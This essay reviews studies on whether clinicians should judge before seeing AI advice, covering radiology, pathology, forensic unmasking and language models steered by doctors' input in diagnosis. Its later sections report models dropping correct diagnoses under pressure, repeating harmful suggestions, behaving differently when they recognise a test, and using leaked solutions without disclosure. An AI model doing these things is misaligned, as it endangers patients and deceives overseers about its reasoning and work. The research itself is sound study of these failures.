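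The test for second-reader products also gives radiologists two looks at every image, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. Comparing the software with a second clinician, an alternative the FDA mentions, would help with this problem.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared seeing AI advice from the start with seeing it after making a first judgment. Their participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags along with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answers.

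The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it. They deliberately favoured X-rays on which the panel had disagreed. The "clearest findings" in the table are those on which the researchers expected the least disagreement.

| | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 89% | 91% |
| Marked a finding as present when the AI flagged it | 65% | 71% |
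| Accuracy, all findings | 90% | 91% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI right | 94% | 96% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI wrong | 66% | 62% |
| Rated the AI as useful | 17% of images | 36% of images |

The radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The AI alone was right on 94% of all findings, so the 2-point loss in accuracy when it was right probably outweighed the 4-point gain when it was wrong. But the groups were so small that the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

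The flags themselves seem to have influenced the advice-first group. These radiologists marked a finding as present 48% of the time when the AI's confidence was just high enough for a flag and 20% of the time when it was just too low, a difference of 28 points. The judge-first group did so 40% and 25% of the time, a difference of 15 points. The 15-point gap presumably reflects real differences between the findings, since this group had mostly settled its answers before seeing any flags. If so, the flags account for roughly the other 13 points of the advice-first group's gap.

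Seeing the AI's advice first mostly influenced how radiologists judged less serious findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the advice-first group marked it as present 67% of the time and the judge-first group 65%. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

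The veterinary radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the answers that had contradicted the AI. Their 90% accuracy is therefore probably close to what they would have achieved without it. They had good reason to switch more often, because the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, according to a rough calculation from the agreement and accuracy figures. Participants in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching study were much more willing to switch.

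Radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want help when they disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues asked all the radiologists to say when they would want a colleague's opinion. When a radiologist marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the judge-first group wanted a second opinion 6% of the time and the advice-first group 11%. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. But when the radiologist and the AI both thought a finding was present, the judge-first group wanted a second opinion more often (3% against 1%). The advice-first group seems to have used the AI's answers to decide where it needed help. These rates are uncertain, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

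Judging first did not take longer. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, and the judge-first radiologists often spent little time on the AI's answers once they appeared. Yet they felt more slowed down by the AI than the advice-first group did. Asked on a seven-point scale whether it made them faster, they gave it 2.5 on average, compared with 4.2 from the advice-first group. Fogliato and colleagues think that people dislike reopening an analysis they have just finished. The gap between the groups' ratings of the AI's usefulness also grew, from less than 10 points over the first five images to as much as 30 over the last five. If that continued in daily work, radiologists might stop looking at the AI's answers.

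Forty images may be too few to show how experts come to use an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or become less careful about checking it. Some still rejected half of its positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. The study did not compare the two orders, but it suggests that the veterinary radiologists' resistance might have faded with experience.

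### Giving the AI too little weight and too much

Experts can also move towards an AI's answers without becoming more accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Two members of the team also ran the fact-checking study in which an AI decided the cases it was confident about.

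The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They sometimes saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They gave their own probability for each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers measured accuracy against the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

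The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They made them less accurate when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist, working alone, would have been confident that the condition was absent.

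An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having more information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that could explain this pattern. The model that fitted best can be written in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

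The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if she didn't. An ideal reasoner would set both exponents to 1, so an exponent of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. An ideal reasoner would count only what the AI's prediction added to their own reading.

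Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is four times as likely for patients who have the condition as for those who don't. If the prediction is based entirely on evidence she hasn't considered, she should raise her probability to 50%. If it is based only on a shadow she has already taken into account, she should stay at 20%. The formula puts her at about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the first error but make the second worse.

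In an arrangement much like judging first, 35 of the experiment's radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then read them again with it. Another 33 read each patient's X-ray several times, with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The other 159 read each one only once. Average error was similar in all three groups. The researchers cannot fully separate the AI's effect on the 35 from the effect of a second reading, though they found no learning effects on accuracy in the other groups.

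The estimates of the two mistakes come from the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays with and without the AI, including those who had always given an unaided answer first. Recording an independent reading therefore doesn't ensure that a radiologist will combine it properly with the AI's. She also has to know how much of the AI's evidence she has already used, and she can't tell that from either answer.

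Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. For one common type of lung finding, they estimate that radiologists should take part in about half of the decisions if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. They first released the paper in 2023 using an AI from 2019, and the best division would be different with a newer system.

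### Pathologists who had judged two weeks earlier

In a more recent experiment, pathologists gave an AI much more weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

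On average, the final estimates were about halfway between the first estimates and the AI's, with a mean weight of 0.51. But Rosbach and colleagues did not use the standard weight of advice. Their measure ignores the direction in which people move:

|final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and her final estimate is 50%, both this measure and the standard formula give 0.5. If she moves away from the AI instead and settles on 30%, the standard formula gives −0.5 but this measure gives 0.25. People rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks later, so some of the 0.51 may be ordinary inconsistency.

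Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression that takes direction into account, which gave the pathologist's first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. Even this may overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without it. A pathologist who corrects a careless first estimate will move towards the truth, and therefore often towards an accurate AI's estimate, even if she ignores it.

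The pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues emphasise that the pathologists could not fully disregard the worse advice. But giving the better advice more than twice the weight suggests considerable judgment, unless much of the difference comes from pathologists correcting their own mistakes on a second look.

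The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In practice, however, the most important question is often whether a sample is above or below a threshold. One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer may wrongly test negative. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, pathologists followed it across this threshold. Although the AI reduced the typical error, more of these changes were wrong (38) than right (29).

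Time pressure raised the mean weight the pathologists gave the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. They wrongly followed the AI across the threshold 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their first estimates, gave the AI somewhat less weight.

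The pathologists seem far more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists, who revised very few of the answers that contradicted the AI. The tasks may explain part of this, since a pathologist can shift an estimate by a few points while a radiologist has to reverse a yes-or-no answer. The delay may matter too, because the radiologists saw the AI's answers right after making their decisions, whereas the pathologists had two weeks to forget theirs. If so, the pathology experiment shows that having judged before gives limited protection, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals where doctors open the AI's diagnosis a moment after recording their own.

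### Describing the evidence before making a comparison

Forensic scientists have a judge-first rule for a related problem. A fingerprint examiner often compares a smudged print from a crime scene with a clear one from a suspect. If she studies the suspect's print first, she knows which details would make a match and may start to see them in the smudge.

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, FBI examiners matched an unclear fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had reasoned backwards, reading details of Mayfield's print into the unclear one.

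Sequential unmasking, a rule in forensic science, is meant to prevent this. The examiner documents what she can see in the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. In a later version, linear sequential unmasking, she may revise her description afterwards, but only within limits and with a record of each change. The Mayfield case is a reason examiners might need such a rule, but we can't tell from a single error how many mistakes the rule prevents.

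The examiner commits herself to less than a doctor who writes down a diagnosis, because she records only what the print looks like. When she sees the suspect's print, she has no conclusion about whose print it is to defend. A doctor could likewise write down the patient's fever, rash and joint pain without naming a disease. That would record what she noticed before the AI could influence her, and she might find it easier to accept the AI's suggestion of dengue. None of the experiments with radiologists or pathologists tried this.

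### Disagreements and token answers

A professional makes the final decision in all of these settings, but the procedures differ in what she has to do after her first judgment. A radiologist using the ImageChecker looks again at particular places on the mammogram. An examiner who follows linear sequential unmasking has to account for any changes she makes. The veterinary radiologists could keep their answers and go on to the next dog, and usually did.

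Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing the AI's answers immediately but asking radiologists to explain in writing when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. Another option is to require a second radiologist's opinion in such cases. A hospital could also add either requirement to a judge-first procedure. Radiologists who judged first rarely re-examined their disagreements with the AI, and either requirement would directly address this problem. However, radiologists might also agree with the AI to avoid the extra work.

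A first answer is a useful check only if the person has thought about it. Someone who is busy, or who expects the AI to be right, can enter anything to make the AI's answer appear. Fogliato and colleagues' form made this easy, because every finding started with a likelihood of 0% and the answer "No". About three quarters of the likelihoods the radiologists submitted were 0%. This figure can't show how often people gave a token first answer, because it covers both groups and many of the zeros were probably sincere, given that only 7% of the findings were present. A form without preset answers would give a better idea of how often this happens.

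Measuring doctors' agreement with the AI or their accuracy would not necessarily reveal token answers. The AI flagged 11% of the findings, so a radiologist who left the whole form untouched would have agreed with it 89% of the time, the same rate as the judge-first group. She would also have been right 93% of the time, compared with the group's 90%. The actual radiologists clearly did much more than leave the form untouched, since they identified about 83% of the findings that were present. To detect token answers, a hospital would need to check how many real problems its doctors find before they see the AI's answer.

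Token answers can also make agreement misleading. For example, a doctor might enter "influenza" for every feverish patient during flu season just to see the AI's diagnosis. If that diagnosis is also influenza, the record will appear to contain two independent opinions, even though the doctor entered hers without considering the case.

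## How far language models bend towards an answer they are shown

The image-reading systems in those studies produced the same output whatever the radiologist had written down. A language model can read the doctor's answer along with the symptoms, so its diagnosis may depend on that answer. Two studies by overlapping teams measured how much the doctor's answer affects the model's diagnosis, one with practising physicians and the other with simulated ones.

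### A trial with seventy physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as a test. They had an hour and worked with a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions from the researchers.

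The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the second-opinion group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
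| Physicians with AI as a second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the second-opinion group's score on its first answers, so part of the rise to 82% may come from taking a second look. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The team designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, and the results are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for the second-opinion group to a 7.6-point advantage for the AI-first group.

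The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps. These two items carry only 4 of each case's 19 marks, and the groups did about equally well on the other 15, so the gap mostly disappears in the total. It still matters, because treatment depends more on the diagnosis and the next steps than on a well-argued list. But the estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 1 to 16 points, and may be even rougher because the test treated every case as separate evidence, although each physician completed about four.

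The second-opinion physicians used the advice, unlike the veterinary radiologists, who kept nearly all their answers. The physicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose by 14.9 points after they saw the AI's analysis. Scores improved in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Three diagnoses out of five

The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. While running the sessions, a team member noticed that the AI didn't seem to be doing this, so the researchers checked 58 cases, 29 from each group, all from two of the six patients.

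The researchers searched the AI's lists for the diagnoses that second-opinion physicians had written before seeing any advice. The AI had read those diagnoses in the second-opinion group but not in the AI-first group, so its lists in the AI-first group show how often it would have named the same diseases anyway.

| The AI's answer contained | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
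|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The AI named all three of the physician's diagnoses in one case out of 29 without seeing them and in 14 out of 29 after seeing them. Two patients are too few to give a precise rate, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI offered five diagnoses per case, so a list that repeats all three of the physician's can include only two that she hasn't thought of.

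So the trial can't show how judging first affects physicians. The second-opinion group may have done worse on the final diagnosis because its members held on to their own answers, as critics of judging first would expect. The AI may also have given them less useful advice because it had read their answers. The groups also differed in that, after the AI's analysis, the second-opinion group automatically saw a table comparing its diagnoses with the AI's, while the AI-first group had to ask for it.

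Separating the explanations would take a third group, whose members answer first but give the AI only the case. Six physicians in the second-opinion group didn't follow the procedure, and some of them accidentally did something close to this by pasting in the case without their answers. Everett and colleagues kept these physicians in the analysis, as trial rules require, and did not report their scores separately.

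### Content steering

A larger study by several of the same researchers, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), looks only at the AI, without physicians. It measures what the researchers call content steering, in which a model includes material the user supplied in what looks like its own analysis, beyond what it would have produced alone.

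Content steering is harder to notice than open agreement. A doctor who reads "You're right, this looks like influenza" knows that the AI is responding to her. If influenza appears third in a list headed "independent analysis", she can't tell whether it would have been there if she hadn't suggested it. To find out, she would have to give the same model the same case again without her answer.

Lopez and colleagues did this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cutting each one off before the doctors' discussion began. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Every configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

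- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the right one, and the expert's next steps.
- The model saw the same list with the right diagnosis removed, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

The model was again told to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician, but the share of answers containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once the model had seen them. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The high starting figure for diagnoses shows that much of the agreement between a model and an expert arises without the model seeing the expert's answer.

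The team also repeated the exercise with GPT-4o on the cases from the physicians' trial. The share of its answers that included at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% when it had not seen the physician's answer to 79.4% when it had. This is better evidence than the check of 58 cases, because the same model answered the same cases in both conditions.

Models differed widely in how much the expert's list swayed them. After seeing it, Gemini 3 Pro with light reasoning named an extra 11% of the expert's diagnoses, while the open model Qwen3, without reasoning, named an extra 49%. For next steps, the increase ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 53 for GPT-4o.

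### What steering does to accuracy

When the expert's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than when they worked alone. All 21 configurations improved. Part of this gain is copying, since a model that only repeated the list would have scored perfectly, but Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning.

When the right diagnosis was missing from the list they were shown, the models included it in their own answers 5.4 percentage points less often than they did alone. Fourteen of the 21 configurations got reliably worse.

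| Configuration | Change after the misleading list (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | −11.7 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, light reasoning | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, heavy reasoning | +0.2 |

The misleading list left out the right diagnosis, as a doctor might if she hadn't thought of it, but didn't argue against it. GPT-4o still dropped the right diagnosis from almost three in ten of the answers that would otherwise have included it, which is a large effect for an omission.

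Showing the model a doctor's list of diagnoses helps it only when the list already contains the right one. The average gain in those cases is 20.4 points, and the average loss in the others is 5.4. Suppose the doctor's list contains the right diagnosis in 60 cases out of 100. At the average rates, showing the model her list adds the right diagnosis to about 12 of its answers in those 60 cases and removes it from about 2 in the other 40. The model's answers, scored alone, improve by 10 cases. But the doctor can read both lists, and she already had the right diagnosis in the cases where the model gained it, so she gains nothing and loses the right diagnosis in 2 cases. With GPT-4o, she would have lost it in 12.

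A doctor may still benefit from the order of the AI's list if she had the right diagnosis on her own list but favoured another. In all 21 configurations, the expert's input made the model more likely to rank the right diagnosis first. Misleading input made it less likely to do so in 13 of the 21.

### Harmful suggestions

The next steps in the misleading condition were mistakes that could delay the diagnosis or hurt the patient. Clinicians rated the potential harm of each on a World Health Organization scale, and the team kept the 246 that could cause some harm. It then counted how many of these the models repeated. The figures are averages over the 21 configurations.

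| Worst likely harm | Repeated at least once in 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once. With heavy reasoning, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 27 such suggestions, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points.

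The middle column makes repetition look more common than it would be for a doctor who asks once. A model that repeats a suggestion in one answer out of ten has an 88% chance of repeating it at least once in 20 answers, but only a 10% chance in a single answer. Some of the repetition also isn't caused by the suggestion, because a model can propose a bad step unprompted. Gemini 3 Pro with heavy reasoning repeated 39% of the mildly harmful suggestions at least once, but its average answer contained at most half a percentage point more of the harmful suggestions than when it had seen none of them. For GPT-4o, the increase was 34 points.

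### Making the model harder to steer

Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies that a hospital could apply without retraining a model. One was to let the model reason for longer before it answered. This cut the accuracy GPT-5 lost to the misleading list from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, and raised its accuracy on the case alone from 75.5% to as much as 82.5%. Qwen3 improved similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which lost little to begin with, did not consistently benefit from extra reasoning.

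Another remedy is to ask the model the same question many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The right-hand column of the table above also shows what would get through this filter. On average, the filter removes about five sixths of the potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated at least once, and for ten of the 21 configurations it removes all of them. It also removes about a fifth of the helpful steps that the expert had proposed.

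The filter helps less than these figures suggest if a doctor would otherwise ask the model only once. It blocks a suggestion that appears in one answer out of ten, but she would rarely have seen that suggestion anyway. A suggestion that appears in six answers out of ten passes the filter, so she now sees it every time instead of 60% of the time. The filter is also weakest for the models where it is most needed. GPT-4o repeated 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions in more than half of its answers, and Llama 3.3 repeated 33%.

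The easiest remedy is to add a statement to the clinician's input. The researchers tried one that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". They also tried telling the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, and tried the two together. They tested these on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

All the versions restored the correct diagnoses that the models had missed when shown the misleading list. With the statement of uncertainty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.0%, slightly better than the 70.5% it scored alone. The models still benefited from a good list. The share of moderately harmful suggestions that the models repeated in more than half of their answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%.

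A doctor who is confidently wrong won't tell the AI that she is unsure, but software could add a statement that she is unsure every time, since it did no measurable harm when the list was right. After a misleading list, though, the statement did little to help GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash rank the right diagnosis first. GPT-5 also still repeated between 37% and 52% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 41% without the statement.

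### Asking the model before showing it the answer

The condition in which the model saw only the case also tests a simpler remedy, which is to ask the model first and show it the doctor's answer later or not at all. The doctor's answer then cannot steer the model's first reply. This takes one run and no special wording, and it works as well for GPT-4o as for Gemini 3 Pro. The prompts and the extra reasoning mostly bring a model back towards the answer it would have given without seeing the list. Extra reasoning is still useful where it improves the model's own diagnosis, as it did for GPT-5.

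The doctor can still judge first, as long as she doesn't include her answer when she asks the model, but neither study tested this with real doctors.

If a doctor withholds her opinion from the AI, it gets no help from her when she is right. Working alone, GPT-5 without reasoning left out the right diagnosis in about a quarter of its answers. A doctor who had the right diagnosis could abandon it because the AI didn't list it. Her opinion may also reflect facts the AI doesn't have, for instance if she suspects dengue because of a trip she hasn't typed in. She can keep the AI from missing such facts by giving it everything she knows about the case except her conclusion.

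Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the model first if it tends to conform. For models that rarely change their answers, they suggest treating the AI's answer as a separate second opinion rather than trying to change it.

### When the doctor argues back

Most doctors who see two different diagnoses will want to discuss them with the model, which then learns their view anyway. Lopez and colleagues simulated this by continuing the conversations in which the model had seen the expert's list and had included the right diagnosis in its own. They asked the model to choose a final diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. An ideal model would always switch in the first case and never in the second.

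| Configuration | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o gave up a correct answer 79% of the time even when the clinician suggested a diagnosis that no experienced doctor would have considered. Its agreement with a clinician is therefore weak evidence that the clinician is right, and a doctor using a model like this would do better to rely on its first answer.

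Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead and also much harder to correct. On the measure of discrimination that Berger and colleagues used for people, GPT-5 scores about 1.2 without reasoning and 0.9 with it, so reasoning made it less likely to change its answer but no better at judging arguments. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two columns cover different cases and a model that reasons more may be wrong only on the harder ones. But it suggests that developers can reduce how often a model visibly agrees with users without improving its judgment about when they are right.

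How a doctor states her view also affects whether a model changes its answer, but the effect differs between models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a right diagnosis 46% of the time when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong one, and 17% of the time when she only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up a right diagnosis 43% of the time when the doctor gave reasons and 74% of the time when she gave none. Advice on how to phrase a disagreement would therefore need to be different for each model.

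### Newer models and other subjects

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and tests outside medicine give a mixed picture of the systems that people use now.

The best-known measurements on personal matters come from the research on sycophancy and personal conflicts discussed earlier, which *Science* published in March 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, people told users that they had acted rightly 39% of the time, and the 11 models in the research did so 49 percentage points more often. The models also took the writer's side 51% of the time in about 2,000 stories where most readers of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. These models date from 2025 or before.

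Researchers at UNESCO and University College London asked 15 models factual questions about climate, then disputed the models' correct answers. They presented the results at the COP31 climate conference in November (BusinessGreen, *'Sycophantic by design'*, 2026). Every model gave up a significant share of its correct answers, most of them at the first objection (Illingworth, *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, 2026). The report doesn't break the results down by model, so readers can't tell whether the newest ones did better.

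Illingworth therefore ran a small test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with 27 conversations about three false claims. Illingworth pressed the systems with plain disagreement, pretended expertise and invented evidence. Only ChatGPT gave way, when it stopped correcting Illingworth after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per system are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result is a warning for doctors, who have real credentials to mention.

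Persistence can have a similar effect. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that chatbots may at first reject an absurd claim, such as that the Earth is flat, then accept it after a few more rounds of pressure. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026).

Developers' own tests do show progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. The company had another AI probe the model in about 4,100 test sessions, and a judge model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models, meaning it offered less unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology. But it was also more discouraging and dismissive than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, which fits the pattern in GPT-5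 of one fault replacing another.

Such scores call for some caution because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. On Claude Mythos 5.2, which replaced version 5.1 in November, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the test transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The figure for version 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little indication of whether this makes the model look better or worse than it is.

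A low score for flattery also doesn't mean that a model resists the user's answer. Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 usually adopted users' suggestions in the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad. Both findings can be true because a model can stop praising its users and still treat what they say as evidence.

Content steering is even harder to see in these scores, because the model doesn't openly agree with anyone. Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring it. The company gave its models programming tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in a later version of the same software. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The test shows that a current model often presents material it has found as though it had worked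 out the answer itself, which is the part of content steering that would mislead a doctor. It doesn't measure deference, because nobody had proposed the solutions to the model as an opinion.

None of these newer tests compares how a model answers when it is shown the user's answer and when it is not. A hospital could make that comparison on a system it has bought by running its past cases twice, once with its doctors' first diagnoses and once without. Lopez and colleagues have published code that runs this comparison on user-supplied cases.
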